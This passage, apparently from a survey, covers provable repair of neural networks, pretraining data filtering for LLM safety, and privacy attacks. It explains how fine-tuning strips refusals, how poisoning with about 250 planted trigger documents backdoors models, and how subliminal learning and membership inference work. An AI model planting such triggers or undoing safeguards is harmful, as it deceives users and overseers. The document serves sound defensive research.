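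The reply to this argument is that a spike needs a steep slope. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input, a limit that mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

If a network's slope is at most $L$ and its output at some point is below the permitted maximum by a margin $m$, the output can't exceed the maximum within a distance $m/L$ of that point. In the example, $m = 0.1$. With $L = 10$, the output is safe within 0.01 of each training point, so points 0.02 apart are enough to prove the rule. The spiky network has a slope of 100, which exceeds the limit.

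The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If distance means the largest change in any single input, each point covers a cell of width 0.02, and a network with $n$ inputs between 0 and 1 needs $50^n$ points. An aircraft network with five inputs needs 312.5 million points, which a computer can manage. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs $50^{784}$, or about $10^{1332}$. Making the network ten times smoother, with $L = 1$, reduces these counts to 3,125 for the aircraft network and about $10^{548}$ for the digit.

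Someone also has to establish $L$, which depends on the trained weights, not the data. The simplest way is to multiply the maximum stretch of each layer, but this often overestimates $L$. For the small network $h_1 - h_2$ from the earlier interval-bounds example, it gives 2, while the true value is 1. Doubling $L$ doubles the number of points needed along every input, so a five-input network would need 32 times as many points in total.

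The trained network must also produce safe outputs at the grid points, regardless of the labels there. The grid argument is therefore a way to verify a network after training, and it works best when the network has few inputs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for small control systems such as a pendulum.

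### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers can use a verifier to find where the network needs more data, instead of covering the input space evenly. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) did this for 45 networks from the ACAS Xu family in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the highest-scoring one. All 45 networks were over 94% accurate, yet 11 violated at least one of three safety rules.

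The repair is a loop:

1. Verify the network by computing exactly which inputs lead to forbidden outputs. A ReLU network is linear wherever no ReLU switches on or off, so these inputs form a set of flat-sided regions.
2. Take the corners of each region as counterexamples. The network is linear inside the region, so the worst violation is always at a corner.
3. Replace the forbidden output at each corner with the nearest allowed one, plus a tiny margin.
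4. Add the corrected records to the training data and continue training.
5. Verify again. Stop if no forbidden region remains and accuracy is at least 93%.

All three rules forbid giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Suppose a network scores it 1.0 and the other advisories 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0. In the nearest allowed output, the two lowest scores both move to about 1.1, with "clear of conflict" slightly higher. The highest-scoring advisory stays the same, so the correction barely conflicts with the rest of the training data.

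The loop repaired all 11 networks, with accuracy changes ranging from −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points. Nine networks took two or three rounds and less than a minute each, and the slowest took 14 rounds and 18 minutes. Repairing a network to satisfy one rule never made it violate another, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the distance between the inputs that the rules cover.

The final verification proves that the 11 networks trained on repaired data are safe. The added records only helped training reach weights that could pass it.

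The rules also need checking. Two of the three concern another aircraft almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, either approaching head-on at high speed or flying in the same direction. As printed, both rules forbid ranking "clear of conflict" last, although it seems the worst possible advice in a head-on approach. The original ACAS Xu networks choose the advice with the lowest score instead of the highest, so the rules may have been carried over without the necessary reversal. This doesn't undermine the test of the repair method, but provably obeying the head-on rule doesn't make a network safer.

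Some networks learn by trial and error and have no labelled records to correct. For a simulated rocket that lands on a barge, Yang and colleagues instead start practice flights from the unsafe states that the verifier finds and penalise unsafe actions during those flights.

### Whether the loop ever stops

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether loops of this kind must eventually finish. Let $s(y)$ be a function that is zero or positive when the output $y$ is allowed and negative when it is forbidden. The goal of repair is then

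$$\min_{w}\ J(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(f_w(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in P,$$

where $J$ measures what the engineer wants to preserve, such as a low training loss. The set $P$ contains infinitely many inputs, so this is infinitely many conditions. The loop replaces them with a finite list, one for each counterexample found so far:

$$s(f_w(x^{(i)})) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

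Each round solves the finite problem, looks for a new counterexample and adds it to the list. If a verifier finds none, the network has the property.

SpecRepair, a tool by Fabian Bauer-Marquart, David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Christian Schilling, follows this formulation closely. It trains the network under constraints, with the training loss as $J$. Any allowed output satisfies a constraint, whereas Yang and colleagues give each counterexample a specific target output, which training balances against the other records.

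Boetius and colleagues reached these results:

| Case | Must the loop stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression models and linear classifiers | Yes, proved |
| A single ReLU neuron | Yes, proved |
| ReLU networks with an unbounded set of inputs | No, disproved |
| Loops that accept any counterexample, however mild | No, disproved |
| Deep networks with a bounded set of inputs | Left open in that paper |

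The choice of counterexample can determine whether the repair loop ever finishes. Suppose a model has one adjustable number $\theta$ and outputs $\theta - x$, and $J$ favours a small $\theta$. The rule requires the output to be at least zero for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so it holds only if $\theta \ge 1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, the verifier might return $x = 0.5$, and the smallest $\theta$ that fixes this violation is 0.5. It might then return 0.75, then 0.875, and so on, with $\theta$ approaching 1 but never reaching it. A verifier that always returned the worst violation would return $x = 1$ in the first round, and the loop would finish after one repair.

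If the inputs have no upper limit, there may be no worst violation. Suppose the rule requires the output $1 - \theta x$ to be nonnegative for all $x \ge 0$, and $J$ favours a $\theta$ close to 1. Only $\theta \le 0$ satisfies the rule. A counterexample at $x = 10$ lowers $\theta$ to 0.1, and one at $x = 1{,}000$ lowers it to 0.001, but no finite list of counterexamples lowers it to zero.

For a linear model on a box of inputs, the worst violation is at one of finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. In a deep network, the worst input can be anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change. The termination argument therefore doesn't cover the most useful cases, including the ACAS Xu rules and robustness to small changes in an image. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) still cite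 the 2023 paper when they write that fine-tuning loses any guarantee of termination.

In practice, the theoretical problem seems mild. Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first counterexample with ones that search for the worst. The worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them took so long that repair was usually slower. Stopping early was consistently faster on ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier. Quick searches that can find counterexamples but can't prove there are none also saved time, although a verifier is still needed at the end.

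The theory helped most with simple models. For linear regression, quadratic programming, an exact method, replaced the usual repair step and outperformed SpecRepair and Ouroboros, a tool that adds counterexamples to the training set.

A loop that never stops never returns a network, so it doesn't certify an unsafe one. But an engineer with a deadline ends up without a proof and can't tell whether another hour would have helped.

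### Controllers that must stay safe over time

The rules so far concern one input and one output. A controller, such as the software that sets a car's acceleration, acts repeatedly, and the effects of a mistake may appear only later. A car may be at a safe distance from the one ahead but already moving too fast to stop in time, so correcting the controller's action at the moment of the crash is too late. Two papers from 2026 repair controllers in ways that account for this delay.

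Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that divide all possible situations into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. Their method, ReachECO, computes every situation the car could reach, step by step. If some of these are unsafe, it looks for other actions that avoid them. If there are none, it goes back one step and tries again. A solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the corrections are satisfied at once, and a small circuit overrides the original controller only in the cells that changed.

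The finite number of cells and actions makes stronger theorems possible. The search must end, either with a controller that is provably safe or with the answer "unknown". ReachECO will find a safe controller if one exists among the options it searches, the method's bounds on the car's motion are tight enough to prove that controller safe, and the solver doesn't run out of time.

Kresse and colleagues also built counterexample loops that retrain the controller on its failures. To limit side effects, they mixed in safe examples of the original behaviour. For adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower one ahead, all three repairs in this table led to provably safe controllers:

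| Repair | Type of controller | Time, including verification | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Cells | 2 seconds | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures | Cells | 25 seconds | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures | ReLU network | 1,760 seconds | 47.8% |

Retraining on counterexamples therefore worked, but it changed nearly all of the cell-based controller's behavior. The results in the table are slightly inflated for all three methods, because they were given in advance the situations from which a crash was unavoidable. Without that information, ReachECO still repaired all five controllers tested and changed 12.6% of decisions. Ordinary fine-tuning for 200,000 more steps didn't make any controller completely safe, even in simulated tests.

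In another experiment, a simulated car completed 1,000 test runs safely, but the verifier couldn't certify its controller and reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the 1,000 runs missed, or it may have been safe and the verifier's bounds too loose to show it. The systems in these experiments have only a few variables, and the proofs assume an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

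Lv and colleagues consider a controller that was provably safe until somebody put a new obstacle in its way. The original proof rests on a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the system's state $x_t$ at time $t$. It is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it obeys

$$B(x_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If $B \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ at the next step too, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle makes some states with $B \le 0$ unsafe, and the proof fails.

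The repair is confined to a box around the obstacle. The certificate is itself a neural network, and the method first tries to change only its last layer. It imposes the certificate's conditions at a finite grid of points, with a margin large enough to cover the gaps between them. This gives a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. If the program has no solution, the method also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both the certificate and the controller inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

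The local repair succeeded for all five obstacles on each of four small control problems. With a limit of two hours per attempt, retraining everything from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle, and on the pendulum it failed even for that one. Where both methods worked, the local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the original controller. With a box 0.6 times the default size, the repair failed on both problems in the published comparison. A box that was too large made the repair much slower.

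Both methods require the system's dynamics to be known. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) covers systems whose dynamics are unknown, using an approach closer to ordinary data repair. A monitor watches the running system and flags states that are unsafe or violate the certificate's conditions. One version also estimates how soon a violation will occur. The flagged states become new training data for both the controller and the certificate. Retraining repeats until the monitor flags no more states, so the controller has been tested but not proved safe. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger acknowledge that correctness can't be guaranteed in this setting without further assumptions about the dynamics.

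### Editing weights until a proof succeeds

Model repair can change a network's weights in a way that provably makes it satisfy a safety rule. Earlier methods fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, so that the output depends linearly on the weights of one late layer. A solver can then find a small change to those weights that satisfies the rule. To cover a whole box of inputs, meaning a range of values for each input variable, these methods have to consider every corner of the box, and a box with 16 input variables has 65,536 corners. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that APRNN, the best of the earlier methods, needs over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for such a box.

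Their own tool, ProRepair, changes the early layers instead. It divides the network into early layers, which turn an input into a list of features, and late layers, which turn the features into a decision. For each counterexample, it finds a small box of features that the late layers provably handle correctly, then adjusts the early layers by gradient descent until the counterexample's features fall inside that box. A verifier then checks the whole set of inputs. If the check fails, ProRepair splits the set in two and repeats the process with new counterexamples.

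ProRepair also uses a counterexample loop, but each counterexample supplies a target for the features instead of a new training record. A theorem guarantees that any network the tool returns has the property, but the tool can stop without returning one.

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that broke the rule that "clear of conflict" must never rank worst when the intruder is distant and slow. ProRepair fixed all 36, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN fixed 8. The comparison covers only this rule, and Ma and colleagues couldn't report the repaired networks' accuracy because the training and test data aren't public. Yang and colleagues had the data for their networks and showed that they stayed accurate after repair. Their loop, which used retraining alone, also fixed every unsafe network it was given, so the 36 to 8 result doesn't imply that editing weights works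 better than repairing data.

Repair is harder for images. In each of 50 attempts on CIFAR-10, ProRepair tried to make a classifier provably robust around one image. It succeeded every time when 20 of the image's 3,072 colour values could change, but only 41 times when 160 could. On handwritten digits, it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels could change, but each by no more than 0.001. The limiting factor here is the verifier, and Ma and colleagues found that a stronger one allowed repairs with more inputs.

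A proof can also cover only a list of individual inputs. In one set of tests, ProRepair and three rival methods were each given 100 digits that a network had misread because of blur, fog or other damage, and all four methods corrected every one. The guarantee from REASSURE, one of the rivals, was as strong as ProRepair's on those 100 digits, but its repair barely helped with other damaged digits. The network read 75.3% of these correctly before repair, 75.4% after repair with REASSURE and 88.1% after repair with ProRepair. REASSURE attaches a small patch for each faulty input, so it works much like a look-up table.

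ProRepair has the same weakness when the fault is harder to learn from few examples. Ma and colleagues gave it 50 images containing a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker had trained the network to misclassify. On one network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object, ProRepair corrected the classification of all 50 images, but the repaired network correctly classified only 33% of other images with the same pattern.

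Retraining a network from scratch on the old data also discards any edits to its weights, so the fault may return. Corrected counterexamples stay in the dataset and can influence every later network, although each network still needs its own proof.

### A fairness proof for 100 people

The fairness tool ProF, from an overlapping team, shows how far a measured improvement can extend beyond what has been proved. Ma and colleagues pick 100 records from the training data. For each record, they define the set of everyone who matches that person except in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. They aim for a network that provably makes the same decision for everyone in each set.

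ProF first bounds the features that the early layers can produce for each set, then trains those layers to make the bounds tighter. This brings similar people closer together but proves nothing yet. In the second step, a solver looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights $W$ and constant $b$ that settles every case:

$$\min\ \lVert \Delta W \rVert_1 + |\Delta b| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{low}_i \ge 0 \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{high}_i < 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 100.$$

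Here $\mathrm{low}_i$ and $\mathrm{high}_i$ are lower and upper bounds on the network's output for everyone in set $i$. An output of zero or more means yes, so everyone in the set gets a yes if the lower bound is at least zero and a no if the upper bound is negative.

Earlier methods don't offer this because they correct only the pairs of people they sample. When a set includes many possible ages, or allows small differences in other attributes, a person who wasn't sampled can still get a different decision. The same kind of gap between training points allowed the spike.

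Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Before repair, an average of 9.2% of the 100 chosen records had someone in their set who would get a different decision. ProF reduced this to zero in every case, as the proof requires. They then measured the same thing across all the records in each dataset:

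| Method | Records with an unfair alternative | Reduction | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 10.56% | | |
| Fine-tuning on records with the protected attribute flipped | 4.13% | 60.9% | −1.81 points |
| GRFT, the best earlier method | 3.02% | 71.4% | −3.32 points |
| ProF | 0.43% | 95.9% | −2.27 points |

The 95.9% is a measured score that the proof does not directly support. The guarantee covers only the sets around 100 of the income dataset's 48,842 records. Still, the improvement seems real, because four tools designed to find unfair decisions found between 84% and 95% fewer of them after repair. GRFT did better than ProF for race in the income data, leaving 0.64% of records with an unfair alternative, compared with 1.48% for ProF.

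The second row is plain data repair, which copies each record, switches the person's sex, keeps the label and trains the network a little more. It lost the least accuracy and took about a second, but it gave no proof of fairness. For sex in the credit data, the unfair share rose from 2.6% to 4.3%.

For this strict version of individual fairness, deleting the protected column and retraining gives a stronger guarantee than ProF because it covers everyone. ProF is more useful when an organisation can't retrain its network or wants a looser definition of similar people. In one test, two people counted as similar if their working hours differed by at most one hour a week, whatever their sex. Deleting the sex column doesn't ensure equal treatment here, because a network trained without it can still treat someone who works 40 hours differently from someone who works 41. Across six tests with looser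 definitions, ProF reduced the average share of records with an unfair alternative from 6.68% to 0.52%, while flipping the attribute reduced it to 4.53%.

A proof for every possible applicant would be undesirable under this definition because it would mean that working hours could never affect a decision. If one more hour of work never changes the decision for any applicant, then adding hours one at a time never changes it either.

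## Filtering the training data of large language models for safety

Proving that a network is safe requires a rule for which outputs are allowed for which inputs, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model, which continues whatever text a person types. Developers want such a model to refuse to give dangerous help, such as advice on making a biological weapon, and never to act on harmful aims. No set $Q$ of allowed outputs captures this requirement, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads can help a student pass an exam or somebody plan an attack. Researchers instead measure safety by counting how many questions about hazardous subjects a model answers correctly, or how many harmful requests it complies with.

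A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Shorter stages, called post-training, then teach it to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo those refusals. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and a major reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

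### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter for hazardous biology in unusual detail. It has four steps:

1. Screen for keywords. A language model draws up a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set, as about 92% did.
2. Classify the rest. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimates the probability that each remaining document is hazardous.
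3. Remove every document whose probability exceeds a threshold, and make up the lost volume with other text. (Some teams rewrite these documents instead.)
4. Train a new model from scratch.

The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training, but each step can introduce errors. A keyword list misses hazardous text that uses other words, and a classifier can learn mistakes from its labels. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more useful biology. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier, which eliminated 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. They did use the classifier on text saved for the end of training, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

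A classifier that does well on test documents can also perform badly on real web text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write some. The best classifier on these documents, a large model that followed written instructions, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed hazards and false alarms, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they added the large model as a second check on real pretraining data, the language models trained on the filtered data answered weapons questions slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic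 ones.

Whole documents may also be too large a unit for filtering. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore labels individual tokens and either leaves the unwanted ones out of the loss or replaces them with a blank. In the paper's tests, this removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

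### What filtered models fail to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing scores 25%, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

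Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well filtering would work for a model that would otherwise answer most weapons questions correctly.

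So far, filtering has set larger models back more than smaller ones on the filtered subject, although larger models might be expected to work out the missing knowledge from what remains. Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which eases the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse to discuss it.

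Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well models ranked the effects of mutations. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

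### How easily the knowledge comes back

Filtering lasts longer than post-training defences when somebody deliberately retrains the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text.

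In absolute terms, though, 10,000 steps is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing, and restoring their own largest protein model cost at most about $80. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the main obstacle may be getting good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Both points seem right, so the protection depends mainly on how hard the removed data is to obtain.

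Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. In their tests, the *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage could disappear. A developer can therefore report how long a filtered model withstood particular attacks, but can't infer from the filtering alone a minimum time that it would withstand any attack.

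Researchers have tried to make the effects of filtering harder to undo with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about hazardous biology, hoping to teach the model wrong answers. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents gave it more exposure to the subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by changing the training method as well as the data. It filtered out medical text, then interspersed ordinary training steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did after filtering alone.

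### Changing behaviour instead of knowledge

Removing text works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the harm. For example, they turned a caption for a photograph of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short essays on why the request was wrong.

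They then gave every model the usual safety post-training, after which almost no harmful requests succeeded. But a little more fine-tuning on school mathematics problems weakened the refusals, and the models now differed:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
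| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added and used to steer answers | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think it hadn't learned how to respond to them because it had never seen anything similar. The method in the last row combines a data repair with a change in how the model runs. During training, a special tag marks harmful passages. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

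O'Brien and colleagues retested some of these models and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest the reason is that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Facts about a pathogen are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts, whereas a model needs no particular fact to comply with a harmful request or be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

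Adding text has worked better than filtering it for improving models' behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text about artificial intelligence in their models' training data. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them. Timing may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that safety data helps in ordinary use when developers introduce it at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

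### What inspecting each record can miss

These filters judge one document or token at a time. Even if every judgement is correct, a model can still give dangerous help, because a user can supply the missing knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

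O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the passage could read it without a model, so the model may add little. This reply is less convincing when the information is scattered over many technical papers. Filtering may still help in that case, because human experts search the web better than novices, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may also search less well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes this argument but reports no known direct test of it in large models. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers can also benefit from the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

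A model can also produce harmful output when every suspicious record has been removed from its training data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe pictures after the researchers removed every training image that any of their automated judges had flagged. With real images instead of synthetic ones, the rate of unsafe output was 23.1%. Generators can perhaps create unsafe pictures by combining elements that are harmless separately. Later fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe output, unlike the fine-tuning on Wikipedia in *Deep Ignorance*.

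In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the fault. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and used planted documents to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

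A filter may need to be more accurate to prevent poisoning than to suppress a subject. Rathi and Radford found that a filter with many labelling errors can still suppress a whole subject, provided that it errs towards removing too much and the model is large enough. Poisoning depends on the number of planted documents that get through, so a filter that removes a very high percentage of them may still leave enough to poison the model. Inspectors also need to recognise planted documents, which may be hard. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model particular responses without showing them in the training data.

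They nevertheless recommend filtering as one defence, along with searching the trained model for hidden triggers. Defenders have an advantage because they can examine the data after the attacker has committed to it. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. The study shows that poisoning a model in pretraining takes few documents, but it didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training, so it doesn't establish that the finished product would be dangerous.

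The hardest case for a record-by-record filter is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a properly formatted sequence, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. No sequence mentioned an animal, so a person reading them would have found nothing to remove. The student picked up the preference from slight differences in which numbers the teacher chose.

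Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, the student named a wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named a wolf 50.4% of the time when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, and 12.9% of the time without that instruction.

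These results come from open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This matters in practice because developers do train on text that other models wrote. Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card, which describes the model's training and testing, lists such text among its sources. A developer can keep track of which model wrote each batch of text and test that model for unwanted traits, without having to find the trait in any individual record.

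### Filtering alongside other safeguards

Developers reveal little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering pretraining data, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI, for instance, wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

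More recent documents are also brief. The Claude Fable 5 card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal information and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future filters. Neither description lets an outsider estimate how much dangerous knowledge a filter kept out.

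Anthropic also relies on safeguards outside the weights. It offers one model in two forms with the same weights. Fable 5, for the public, has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for vetted organisations that defend critical software, lacks some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a similar arrangement. Open-weight developers can't depend on such safeguards, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

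Safeguards outside the weights are also easier to correct than pretraining filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it over several weeks so that it would block fewer legitimate questions. If a pretraining filter removes too much biology, the developer has to teach the model the missing material afterwards or pretrain it again.

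## Protecting privacy by changing the records before training

A filter can keep a dangerous subject out of a language model even if it misses a few documents. Protecting privacy leaves less room for error, because a model could learn Anna's diagnosis from one hospital record even if a million others were deleted.

### How a network leaks

Language models sometimes repeat their training text. An attacker can have a model generate a large amount of text and then pick out the passages that look copied. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that about one in 1,000 of the 100-character passages a model generated came word for word from its training data.

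Membership inference also works on other kinds of network. The attacker already has Anna's record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If the training set consists of patient records from an addiction clinic, a positive answer reveals that Anna was a patient there.

Networks tend to be more confident about records they trained on, but some records are easy for any network. In LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, the attacker accounts for this by training many "shadow" networks on similar data, some with Anna's record and some without. The attacker then measures the gap between each shadow network's two highest scores on her record. This gives one bell curve of gaps for each group, and the attacker checks which curve better fits the target network's gap.

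An attack's hit rate is the share of training records it correctly identifies, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, ran the LiRA attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The hit rate was 1.5%, which is low but 150 times the rate from guessing. Most photographs were fairly safe, but a few unusual or mislabelled ones were badly exposed.

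Language models are harder to attack. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, attacked models with up to a billion weights. In practical settings the attack scored below 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is also much less reliable against networks trained to avoid overfitting. These results are reassuring about typical records, but a better attack could still expose more.

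### Removing names and identifiers

A hospital that wants to train on its notes usually starts by deleting names, dates and phone numbers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes a free tool that combines fixed rules, a network trained on clinical notes and a language model that runs inside the hospital. The tool found 94% to 99% of the identifying details in its tests. At that rate, a collection with a million such details would still contain 10,000 to 60,000 of them after deletion. Finding more usually meant deleting more ordinary text.

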